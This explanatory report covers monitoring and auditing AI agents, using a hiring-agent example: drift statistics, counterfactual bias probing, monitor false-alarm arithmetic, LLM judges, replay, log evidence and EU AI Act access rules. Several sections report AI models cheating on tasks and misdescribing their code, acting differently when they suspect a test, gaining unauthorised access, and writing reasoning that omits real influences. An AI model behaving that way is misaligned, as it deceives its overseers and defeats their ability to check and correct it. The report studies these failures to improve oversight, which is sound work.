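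PSI = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. In this example, a large number of recent graduates apply to the employer:

| Years of experience | Share in tests | Share this month | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30% | 50% | 0.20 × 0.511 = 0.102 |
| 3–9 | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × −0.357 = 0.054 |
| 10 or more | 20% | 15% | −0.05 × −0.288 = 0.014 |
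| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.170 |

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and above 0.25 a large one. A PSI of 0.17 is therefore a moderate change that someone should review.

They might find that the agent's accuracy has improved. If it reads graduation years correctly in 99% of CVs in the top row, 98% in the middle row and 94% in the bottom row, its overall accuracy has risen from 97.5% in the tests to 97.9% now, because more of the CVs are now short and short CVs are easier to read. The PSI measures only how much the mix of applicants has changed, and that change can raise or lower accuracy.

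Accuracy can also fall while the PSI stays at zero. If the employer's office jobs start to require German and the same kinds of people keep applying, the correct ranking changes even though the inputs don't. An agent that still ranks people by the old requirements will make more mistakes, and measuring only the inputs won't detect the increase.

The PSI is also unreliable for small samples. With ten groups and 50 applicants for a post, it would average about 0.18 even if the applicants came from the same population as before. An employer that calculated it separately for every vacancy would get many false alerts.

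*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) shows how questions with known answers can reveal a fall in accuracy. It examines a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field and looks up its answers in 84,000 documents. Its operators rebuilt the document collection three times in six weeks without reassessing the system. The model's weights stayed the same, but its rate of false answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. (The 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 1.2 to 6.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.) The compliance software detected the first rebuild by comparing fingerprints of the collection, but that comparison could not show whether the answers had become less accurate.

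The hiring company could do the same with 500 CVs whose facts it has already checked, and run them after every change. It would have to replace some of them now and then, because applicants' CVs change too. This would work well for graduation years, but not for the ranking.

### Equal treatment

The employer can calculate recommendation rates, and the impact ratio that New York City requires, only if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. The law also limits how it may use some of that information. Even with complete data, rates for small groups are imprecise. If 60 applicants in a month belong to an ethnic minority and the agent recommends 16 of them, their rate is 27%, the same as for all applicants. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 39%, so the agent could be treating them considerably worse or better than average. The employer would have to combine several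 months of data for a more precise estimate, and a fault could affect many people in the meantime.

Counterfactual probing avoids both problems by using test cases in place of real applicants. The tester changes one detail of a request, such as the implied sex, and compares the results. For the hiring agent, the company could make a male and a female version of each of 500 CVs. The agent might treat both versions alike in 470 pairs, recommend only the man in 25 and recommend only the woman in five. If it favoured neither sex, a split at least as uneven as 25 to five would occur about three times in 10,000. The gap is only four percentage points, which a comparison of 250 real men with 250 real women would usually fail to distinguish from chance.

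Paul and Nandy use the method on free text, which has no yes-or-no answers to compare. They replace "bias" with eight features that software can measure, including the balance of cautious and optimistic words, the number of direct instructions, and how often the answer contains a disclaimer. In 500 probes of the advice chatbot, three of the eight depended on the user's implied demographics. The strongest effects were on how the chatbot framed risk and how firmly it made recommendations.

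Testing eight features at once makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Paul and Nandy use the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. The smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect) must be below 0.05 ÷ 8, the next below 0.05 ÷ 7, and so on. Their three features pass easily. But they don't report how large the differences were in this case. Someone deciding whether to switch the chatbot off would need to know, because with enough probes even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

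Probing could also miss the surname fault. If the tester changes only the title, from "Ms Novak" to "Mr Novak", the agent searches for the same surname and gets the same empty answer, so both versions do equally badly. The monthly count would show the gap, though not whether the language model itself preferred men. An employer should use both methods, since each can find faults that the other misses.

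### The arithmetic of an automated monitor

For rare events, reading a sample by hand is slow, so companies use automated monitors. Suppose that 12 of the agent's 12,000 emails a month reveal one candidate's personal details to another. A monitor reads every email. It catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, which sounds decent. This is what it produces in an average month:

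| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad emails | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Good emails | 239.8 | 11,748.2 | 11,988 |
| Total | 250.6 | 11,749.4 | 12,000 |

Only about 11 of about 251 flags are real. More than 95% are false alarms because there are nearly a thousand good emails for every bad one. The monitor is still useful because a person spending a minute on each email could read the flagged ones in about four hours, compared with 200 hours for all 12,000. But after 50 false alarms in a row, she may stop reading carefully.

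The company could make the monitor less sensitive. If that cut the false alarm rate to 0.5% and the detection rate to 70%, the monitor would raise about 68 flags a month, about eight of them correct, but it would miss three or four bad emails a month instead of about one.

Auditors and managers often want an error rate, not a pile of flags. The share of emails flagged isn't the error rate, but they can correct it if they know how often the monitor is wrong:

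true rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. In the example, the flag rate is 250.6 ÷ 12,000, or 2.088%. The estimate is (2.088% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), or 0.1%, which is correct.

But this estimate is reliable only if the company knows the false alarm rate almost exactly. If it assumes 1.9% instead of 2%, the same flag rate gives an estimate of 0.21%, or about 26 bad emails instead of 12. If it assumes 2.1%, the estimate is slightly below zero, which is impossible. An error in the detection rate matters much less here. Assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only to 0.11%. To measure a 2% false alarm rate to within a tenth of a point, the company would have to run the monitor on about 75,000 emails it knew were good, more than six months' worth.

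So for rare events, an error rate calculated from flags alone is unreliable. It's better for a person to check the flags and report how many were real, as long as they make clear that this number is a minimum. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that uncertainty in monitoring results was "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Reporting a corrected rate without a margin of error is a good example of this.

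Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this kind of search across about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. The company ran the search after its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

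That is reassuring, but less than it might seem from the figure of 481 million. The best evidence of the search's detection rate is that it found all four known incidents, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 47%. The four incidents were also similar, since all came from tests built by the same partner, and a different kind might have been harder to spot. An earlier search had also missed a whole set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. A monitor can flag only what it is given to read, so a list of what it covered matters as much as its error rates.

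### What a clean sample shows

If a person checks n randomly chosen cases and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. By the rule of three, it is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure.

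| Clean random checks | Failure rate is below about | Failures still possible in 12,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 360 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 72 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12 |

The first stage of Utah's prescribing pilot covers 100 checks. Even if all of them are clean, they can rule out only a very high failure rate, not a moderately high one. With 500 clean checks, the upper limit on the failure rate is one-fifth as high, but it still allows 72 failures a month. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 checks without a failure. If the reviewer finds one failure in n checks, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and she needs more than 4,700 checks to show the same thing.

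The rule also works only if the sample is random and the reviewer recognises every failure. If she notices only half of them, the limit doubles, to 0.2% for 3,000 clean checks. For the surname fault, a reviewer who saw only the agent's scores and summaries might notice none of the failures, and the calculation would be useless however many cases she checked.

The number of checks matters much more than the share of cases checked, so a small share of a large number can be enough. Paul and Nandy say the operators of the advice chatbot review only 50 of 12,000 answers a day, or 0.4%, which is far too few to detect a 5% drop in quality with 95% confidence. Whether they are right depends on what the 5% means. If it means that one answer in 20 is bad, 59 random checks would probably find at least one, so 50 is only slightly too few. If it means measuring a rate to within five percentage points,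 the operators might need 385 checks, which would take eight days at 50 a day. A larger sample would find problems sooner, but a non-random sample, such as the first 50 answers each morning, would be a bigger problem.

### Language models as judges

Reading 3,000 emails by hand is tedious, so companies increasingly ask a language model to judge another model's work. Like any other monitor, the judge has a detection rate and a false alarm rate, and someone has to measure both.

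How often a judge agrees with people is a poor measure of how well it detects errors. Suppose recruiters check 200 of the agent's CV summaries and find six that misstate the CV. A judge that approved every summary would agree with the recruiters 97% of the time and catch none of the errors. A better measure is the share of the six bad summaries that the judge catches. If it catches five, its detection rate is 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to nearly 100%. To narrow that interval, the company has to collect many more bad summaries or create some deliberately, though the created ones may not resemble the real ones.

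The judge also needs the CV to detect that the search result contradicts it. If the judge is given only the search result and the score, a low score for a candidate with no recorded experience looks reasonable. If the judge is the same model as the agent, it may make the same mistake for the same reason.

People who check an automated judge can also make mistakes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that a model could cheat on. An automated grader marked some of the solutions as cheating. Peralice skimmed them, found the model's explanations convincing, and suspected a bug in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code and that the grader was right. Anyone who labels cases to test a judge should therefore look at what the agent did rather than rely on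 its account.

Consistency is easier to measure, since it doesn't require ground truth. The software company can run a copy of the agent five times on each of 200 CVs, with the emails switched off, and count how often the recommendation changes.

A score based on one try per CV can't show how consistent an agent is. One agent with a score of 97% might always fail on the same 3% of CVs and never on the rest. Another might have a 3% chance of failing on any CV, and would then get all five tries right on only 86% of them. The first agent has a fault that an engineer can look for. The second is a bit of a lottery for every candidate. (A consistent agent can of course be consistently wrong. The surname fault gives the same bad result every time.)

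An engineer investigating inconsistent answers also needs to know the settings of each run. The advice chatbot used a setting that adds randomness to its answers, but its operators didn't log it for each request. Two users could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, with no record to help explain the difference.

### Models that suspect a test

All these methods are usually easier to apply before release, on test cases with known answers. The results are useful only if the model behaves the same way in real use, but recent models often suspect they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng Tech's summary of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

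A model can show awareness of being tested without acting differently. Anthropic looked for signs of changed behaviour using tools that read the model's internal states and a judge that scored each transcript. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, the judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to adjust the test results. The judge's errors would also affect the 43% figure.

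Peralice's experiment measured the size of the effect, but only on one task, which was designed to tempt the model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work tentative, and one artificial task can't show how the model behaves for ordinary customers. But if a safety test resembled the version with the extra line, and real use the version without it, the test would understate the cheating by a factor of almost five. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the general worry that a model may seem more honest and cooperative in tests than in use, especially if it infers that its release depends on the result.

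A model can also mistake a real situation for a test and cause real harm. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. So it isn't safe to assume that a model always behaves better when it suspects a test.

Test awareness makes data from real use more valuable. If the hiring agent reveals someone's details in 12 of 12,000 live emails but in none of 3,000 test emails, the company should question whether its tests are realistic. If the failure rate were the same in both settings, 3,000 tests would produce no failures only about 5% of the time. The company could repeat the tests with copies of real applications, which would give the agent fewer clues that it was being tested.

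But a model could also behave better in real use when it believes it is being watched, and Rao and colleagues list such deceptive behaviour under monitoring as an obstacle. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, find that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

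Live data also cover only what has already happened. If no applicant hides instructions to the agent in a CV in January, the January logs contain no evidence of how the agent would respond. To find out, the software company still has to write such a CV and give it to the agent, which may well suspect a test.

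## What can an auditor establish from a log?

Suppose a bank runs two AI agents. One reads confidential documents about planned mergers, and the other sends messages to the trading desk. Both have permission to do this, and the log marks every action as allowed. But if a message included information from those documents, the traders received inside information. An auditor can't tell from the log whether that happened. The log shows a read at 9:02 and a message at 9:40, and it would show the same two entries if the message had nothing to do with the mergers.

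In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) uses a case like this to work out what a log must contain to count as evidence of a legal fact.

### Labels and relations

Under Janssen's criterion, a record answers a yes-or-no question about specific events if some procedure can work out the correct answer from the record alone, in every case the question covers. So if two situations leave identical records but have different correct answers, the record doesn't answer the question. The criterion doesn't cover fairness or other properties that depend on many runs.

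According to Janssen, a record needs two things to pass this test. It must label events by legal category, such as "inside information" or "outside recipient". It must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as whether a message derived from a document, or whether a person had authority at the time. He applies this to four questions, which would also come up in hiring:

| Question | What a plain action log shows | What the log must add | Hiring example |
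|---|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the organisation's control? | The agent sent something | The category of the data and where the channel leads | An email to one candidate contains another's health details |
| Could a person have intervened? | The action went ahead | Who had the authority to stop it, and how long they had | A rejection goes out two seconds after the recruiter gets an alert |
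| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read, another sent | A link from the source to the message, and labels for both | Notes from a confidential complaint reach the agent that scores a former employee |
| Was delegated authority valid when somebody used it? | Somebody used it | When it began, what it covered, whether anyone had revoked it | A recruiter approves a rejection two days after losing her approval rights |

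An auditor needs both the link and the labels. Without the labels, she can see that text moved from one place to another, but not that the law protected it. If only the link is missing, she can see that one agent read inside information and another wrote to traders, which is grounds for suspicion but not proof that the information passed between them.

The criterion is necessary but not sufficient, because a log can contain every label and link and still be incomplete or false, even if it is tamper-evident. The criterion also covers only flows that software can record. If an employee reads the merger file on one screen and types a message on another, the log will contain no link between the two.

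The argument is sound but close to a tautology, and Janssen lists triviality as a possible objection. He also accepts labels in any "functionally equivalent form". This matters in practice because an auditor hardly needs a label if the log keeps the full text of the merger file and the message, and both contain the same unpublished share price. Explicit labels are more useful when the auditor has 12,000 runs a month to search, or when the company has deleted the text for privacy reasons.

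Janssen has planned an experiment to test the criterion, in which three panels of experts would examine the same cases. The first panel would get only the actions, the second would also get the links, and the third would get the actions, links and labels. The experts could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine". If the first panel did as well as the third on questions that depend on a relation, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. The July 2026 version has no results, and Janssen had not yet recruited the experts, so it isn't known how much links and labels help real auditors.

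He concludes that a plain log may satisfy at least part of the AI Act's logging duty in Article 12 without being evidence that a person could have stopped a particular action, as Article 14 on human oversight envisages. He doesn't claim that the Act requires any particular format.

### Rules about one run and rules about many

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program run and stops it before a violation. One example is "no Send after FileRead", a rule whose breach can be proved from a single run. The monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file yet. It allows everything before the first read and rejects any attempt to send after it.

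*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls a rule of this kind a trace property, because whether a run is acceptable depends on that run alone. A trace property P is the set of acceptable runs, and a system whose possible runs form the set T satisfies it if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H, so whether it complies depends on all its possible runs together.

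An auditor can't tell from a single run whether a system meets a limit on mean response time. Suppose the average over all runs must be no more than one second, and one of the system's ten runs takes three seconds. If the other nine take half a second each, the average is 0.75 seconds and the system passes. If they take one second each, the average is 1.2 seconds and it fails.

Non-interference, the rule that matters for the deal room, requires that secret inputs have no effect on what people without clearance can observe. Here are two possible versions of the bank's system:

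| Deal room contains | Message from system 1 | Message from system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A planned merger with Acme | "Buy Acme" | "Buy Acme" |
| No merger | "Buy Acme" | "Hold Acme" |

System 1 would have recommended Acme anyway, perhaps because of its published results. System 2 leaks the secret. If there really was a merger, the bank's log contains only the first row, which is identical for both systems. Finding the leak requires comparing two runs that differ only in the secret. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if a fixed number of runs, k, is always enough to expose a breach of a rule, testers can check k copies of the system side by side as if they were one system. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) surveys the formal languages that computer scientists have since developed for writing such rules.

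An engineer can avoid the second run by tagging everything from the deal room and keeping the tag through each later step. A single trace then shows whether tagged material reached the traders. But the tag can disappear when a language model summarises a document in its own words, as these models often do. Schneider points out that monitors presented as preventing information flow actually enforce a stricter rule. For example, the bank could forbid all messages to traders after either agent has opened the deal room, which would stop the leak but also block harmless messages such as the canteen menu.

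The hiring agent is subject to both kinds of rule. "A recruiter approved the email before it went out" is a trace property, so an auditor can check it from one complete trace. "The candidate's sex made no difference to her score" is a hyperproperty, which has to be checked by comparing runs. The log doesn't contain a second run with the candidate's sex changed, so the auditor has to create one by counterfactual probing.

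### Replaying a decision

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines replay as re-running or re-evaluating a decision against the same recorded inputs. Asking a model in March why it rejected someone in January is not replay, because the model will write a new explanation whether or not it has access to the original reasons.

Replay can mean playing back the recorded answers or calling the model again. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each response from a model or tool under a fingerprint of the request and returns it during playback, so the result is always the same. An auditor could use this to check that a score of 38 led to a rejection under the employer's cut-off. But playback can't show whether the model would give 38 again. To test that, the auditor has to call the model, and the supplier may have changed it since. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder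 for agents, therefore calls a rerun a month later "a new experiment".

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, sets out what a useful rerun has to hold fixed. For application 4471, the one with the empty work-history search, the software company would need to keep:

- the CV, the job description, the agent's instructions and the definitions of its tools
- the exact version of the model
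- the settings it actually sent to the model (some of Khatchadourian's own logs recorded a temperature of zero, although the requests had left that setting out)
- the answers from the database, which may have changed since January
- the rule for when the agent stops, and the code that turns the model's text into a decision.

When Khatchadourian's software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, and the logs don't show which decisions were defaults. If a hiring agent's default were "reject", its log could contain rejections the model never made.

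Even with all this, identical inputs can produce different outputs. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature setting controls how random each choice is. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so in theory the output should never change, but in practice it does. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces this variation to rounding.

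A candidate's score could depend on how busy the supplier's server was when it processed the request, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can change the rounded total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they occasionally change which token the model picks, and everything after that token can then differ.

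Thinking Machines Lab asked one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With calculations that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same, but a separate test job slowed from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running models on one's own servers. Customers of a hosted model depend on what the supplier offers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs from OpenAI's service still differed at a few positions when requests fixed the random seed, a number meant to make random sampling repeatable.

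A different wording matters much less to a candidate than a different decision. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, measured both decisions and the steps behind them. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 100 invented financial cases three times. On average, 94–95% of the runs gave the most common decision for their case. But only 45–52% followed the most common path, meaning the same tools with the same inputs and results in the same order. Since the lowest possible figure with three runs is 33%, the paths were not very repeatable at all. (The requests didn't set the temperature to zero, so ordinary chance probably explains much of this.)

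In one of three runs, Sonnet searched for earlier fixes with one phrase and found nothing. In the other two, it used a different phrase and found a record of 50 similar cases. It made the same decision in all three runs, but a hiring agent that found a candidate's work history in only some runs might make different decisions about that candidate.

Khatchadourian also shows that agreement between records is no evidence that they are complete. He deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs and, in a second test, deleted every call. The records of repeated runs still agreed perfectly in both tests, because they had lost the same entries. Comparing the records with a separate list of completed calls exposed every deletion.

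An auditor therefore can't conclude from a few reruns that the agent would always reject a candidate. If the agent would recommend her in one run out of ten, three reruns would all end in rejection 73% of the time, and it would take 29 reruns to bring that chance below 5%.

The auditor doesn't need to rerun the model to establish what happened in January. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that tracing a result doesn't require repeating the model's output but does require a record of the inputs, the calls to other systems, the checks and the result that the organisation adopted.

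Reruns are most useful for finding causes. The auditor could rerun application 4471 twenty times with the empty database answer and twenty times with the work history under the former surname. If the scores were 35–42 in the first set and 68–75 in the second, the empty answer almost certainly caused the low score, at least for that version of the model. The tools for this are immature. NovaFabric has an experimental mode for changing recorded answers, but a changed tool answer doesn't yet reach the agent during the rerun.

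### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the trace of application 4471, the text might include "no records found, so little experience". Experiments show that such text often leaves out what influenced the answer, so it may not give the auditor a full explanation.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises earlier studies of models' written reasoning. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that misleading cues in a prompt could change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the reasoning's influence on the final answer varied considerably between tasks. Later, Chen and colleagues put hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

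Young applied the same method to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A company that logs only the answers users see will lose many of the models' acknowledgements. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses the same data and finds that the two texts diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. The rate ranged from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another.

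These experiments used exam questions, but there is some evidence from a hiring task too. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that when models decided whether to interview candidates, some factors changed their decisions without appearing in their reasoning.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested CV screeners built on four language models and found that stated reasons can change to fit a decision. In 93 comparisons, an instruction from someone without the authority to give it reversed the screener's decision, and every time the justification had a new problem. In one example, the screener changed a required qualification from "not met" to "met" for the same CV. When the decision didn't change, only eight of 2,098 justifications had a new problem.

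An auditor who saw only the reasons in that example would see nothing unusual in the shortlisting. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend that the record have separate entries for the evidence in the CV, the assessment of each qualification, any authorised exception, and the decision. Otherwise nobody can tell a candidate who had the required degree from one for whom a manager waived it. They haven't tested whether such records help reviewers find mistakes, but separating the entries takes little work and seems worth doing.

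The more often a model leaves influences out of its reasoning, the less an auditor can infer from an omission. Suppose she initially puts the chance that a candidate's sex influenced the score at 10%, and the reasoning doesn't mention sex. If the model's reasoning mentions such influences 89.9% of the time, and never mentions one that wasn't there, the chance falls to about 1%. If it mentions them 39.7% of the time, the chance falls only to about 6%. Those are the highest and lowest rates in Young's study, and models may well mention the influence of sex less often than that of a hint in an exam question.

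Logged reasoning may also become weaker evidence as models improve. According to ifeng Tech's summary of research by AISI, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. A recruiter needs only about five minutes to assess an application, so a model like this could plausibly score one without writing down any of the reasoning that mattered, although the maths results may not carry over to CVs. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, also expect OpenAI's increasingly capable models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning, though they call their measures imperfect.

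Written reasoning is still worth keeping, mainly as a source of leads. If it mentions an empty search result, an auditor can edit that result and check whether the score changes. She should run the paired test even if the reasoning never mentions the candidate's sex, because that omission is very weak evidence that sex didn't affect the score.

### What a rejected applicant could learn

The candidate who submitted application 4471 might ask the employer these questions. The answers are based on a log that keeps full content, including database responses and approvals.

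| Her question | What the log can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent receive my whole CV? | Yes or no, by comparing her CV with the logged copy | Whether the model gave each part proper weight |
| What did it look up about me? | Each search and its result | Whether the database was correct |
| Did a person make the decision? | Who approved it and when | Whether she read the application, or had the authority, unless the log records permissions |
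| Did anyone make an exception to the rules? | Yes or no, if the log keeps exceptions separate | Whether the exception was justified |
| Why did I score 38? | What the model received and what it wrote | Which facts produced the score; this takes reruns |
| Would other wording have helped? | Nothing | The answer takes reruns with a reworded CV |
| Did my sex count against me? | Only an explicit mention | Whether sex had an effect; this takes paired reruns, and group rates can point to a problem |
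| Would I have been good at the job? | Nothing | Nobody knows |

If an auditor reran the agent on a reworded version of the candidate's CV and it scored 55, the change would show that the agent is sensitive to wording, but not which of the two scores she deserved. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) measures how often decisions between candidates change when a CV's presentation changes but the competence it describes doesn't. It calls this the flip rate, and notes that a flip can correct a wrong decision as well as introduce one.

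The most useful answer for application 4471 is in the trace, which shows that a search under the surname Novak returned no results. The candidate can recognise the mistake from that entry alone, without knowing anything about language models, and can tell the employer which name to search for.

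## Who may see the records, and what limits access?

The log entry for the empty search helps the candidate only if she can see it, and the AI Act gives her no right to see the log. Public authorities have a right to see it, but nothing requires them to check it before something goes wrong.

### Who can demand evidence

*Article 21*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets an authority that gives reasons demand the documentation a provider needs to show that its system conforms, as well as the automatic logs under the provider's control. If an employer that deploys the system holds the logs, the authority can seek them from the employer, because Article 74 extends the EU's general product surveillance rules to deployers.

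The European Commission's *Article 74* page states that authorities also get full access, where their task requires it, to the provider's training, validation and testing data sets. They can get source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have either exhausted the tests and checks possible with the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. This order is inconvenient for investigating the surname fault, since a few lines of code would show that the query uses only the current surname. But if the log omits the database's answers, the authority has a good argument that the other checks are insufficient.

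National authorities have less direct access to information from the firm that supplies the language model. An authority that can't finish its investigation without information about the model can ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days with the information it considers relevant.

If one company built both the model and the agent, the AI Office supervises it directly. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the Office's officials can enter premises, copy records, question staff and order the company to retain data. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by decision risks daily penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is about €274,000 a day.

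| Who | What the AI Act lets them get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation, data sets and logs; source code as a last resort | Must justify requests for logs and code |
| Equality body or similar | Information and documents that the market surveillance authority holds or can request | Must go through that authority |
| Notified body (an officially designated outside assessor) | Documentation, data sets, premises; model parameters as a last resort | Has no role for hiring systems |
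| Deployer | Instructions for use, and the logs it holds itself | The provider's logs depend on the contract |
| Affected person | An explanation from the deployer | No right to the log |
| Researcher or journalist | Public registration details | Anything more depends on the company |

Under the amending regulation, equality bodies now get access to records through the market surveillance authority. If the documents don't settle whether someone's rights were breached, an equality body can ask that authority to organise technical tests, according to an unofficial copy of *Article 77*. Equality bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws, but without such powers, their discrimination inquiries depend on how quickly the authority acts.

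The candidate can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the agent's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The employer could reply that the agent scored her low on experience, without mentioning the search. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that this right may have limited practical effect because data protection law already contains a similar one.

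Data protection law may well help her more, because it entitles people to a copy of their personal data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, she could probably request the agent's note "little experience" and the record of the search it ran on her surname. The employer could still withhold parts that reveal trade secrets or other people's data.

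### Self-assessment before release

No outsider has to see these records before a hiring system goes on sale, because the provider assesses its own compliance. The European Commission's *Article 43* page calls this "internal control". According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* page, the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and verifies its design process. Article 43 gives notified bodies no role in evaluating hiring systems, although Verma and colleagues describe these bodies as evaluating them too.

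Even the provider of a biometric system can avoid assessment by a notified body if it fully applies harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body that does take part can demand more tests or run its own, visit the premises and carry out periodic audits. If all other reasonable means fail, it can also examine the trained model and its parameters.

The Commission can extend this procedure to hiring systems without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies exist. The best evidence for that judgement would come from authorities that request a random sample of providers' files and logs instead of waiting for complaints.

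### What each level of access lets an auditor find

An auditor whom a company invites in can see only what the company agrees to show. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort this access into four kinds. Applied to the hiring agent, they look like this:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Different scores for matched male and female CVs |
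| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each output | Recommendations that nearly went the other way |
| White-box | The model's weights and activations (its internal values during a run), and the ability to retrain it | Whether the model represents a candidate's sex internally |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documents and internal test results | A query that searches only one surname |

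*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, because it lets the auditor query the actual system as often as she likes and see how it behaves. Casper and colleagues agree that black-box tests are useful, but object that they can show that failures exist and can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

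White-box access lets auditors calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad output, which is much more efficient than guessing. They can also retrain the model slightly to see whether harmful abilities remain after safety training. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards.

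They also suggest checking whether a model lacks certain information. If no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't flatter users' politics than any set of examples. The same test for a job candidate's sex would rarely reassure anyone, because a language model that reads a CV with a first name on it almost certainly represents the person's sex, whether or not it uses that information.

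The deepest access isn't always the most useful. An auditor who had all the language model's weights would learn nothing from them about the surname fault, which is in the database query. Black-box tests could easily miss it too. If she submitted 500 invented CVs, every search would come back empty because none of the people would be in the work-history database, and she couldn't distinguish the fault from this effect of her test. To find it, she would need the source code, the traces, or someone to add test records to the database.

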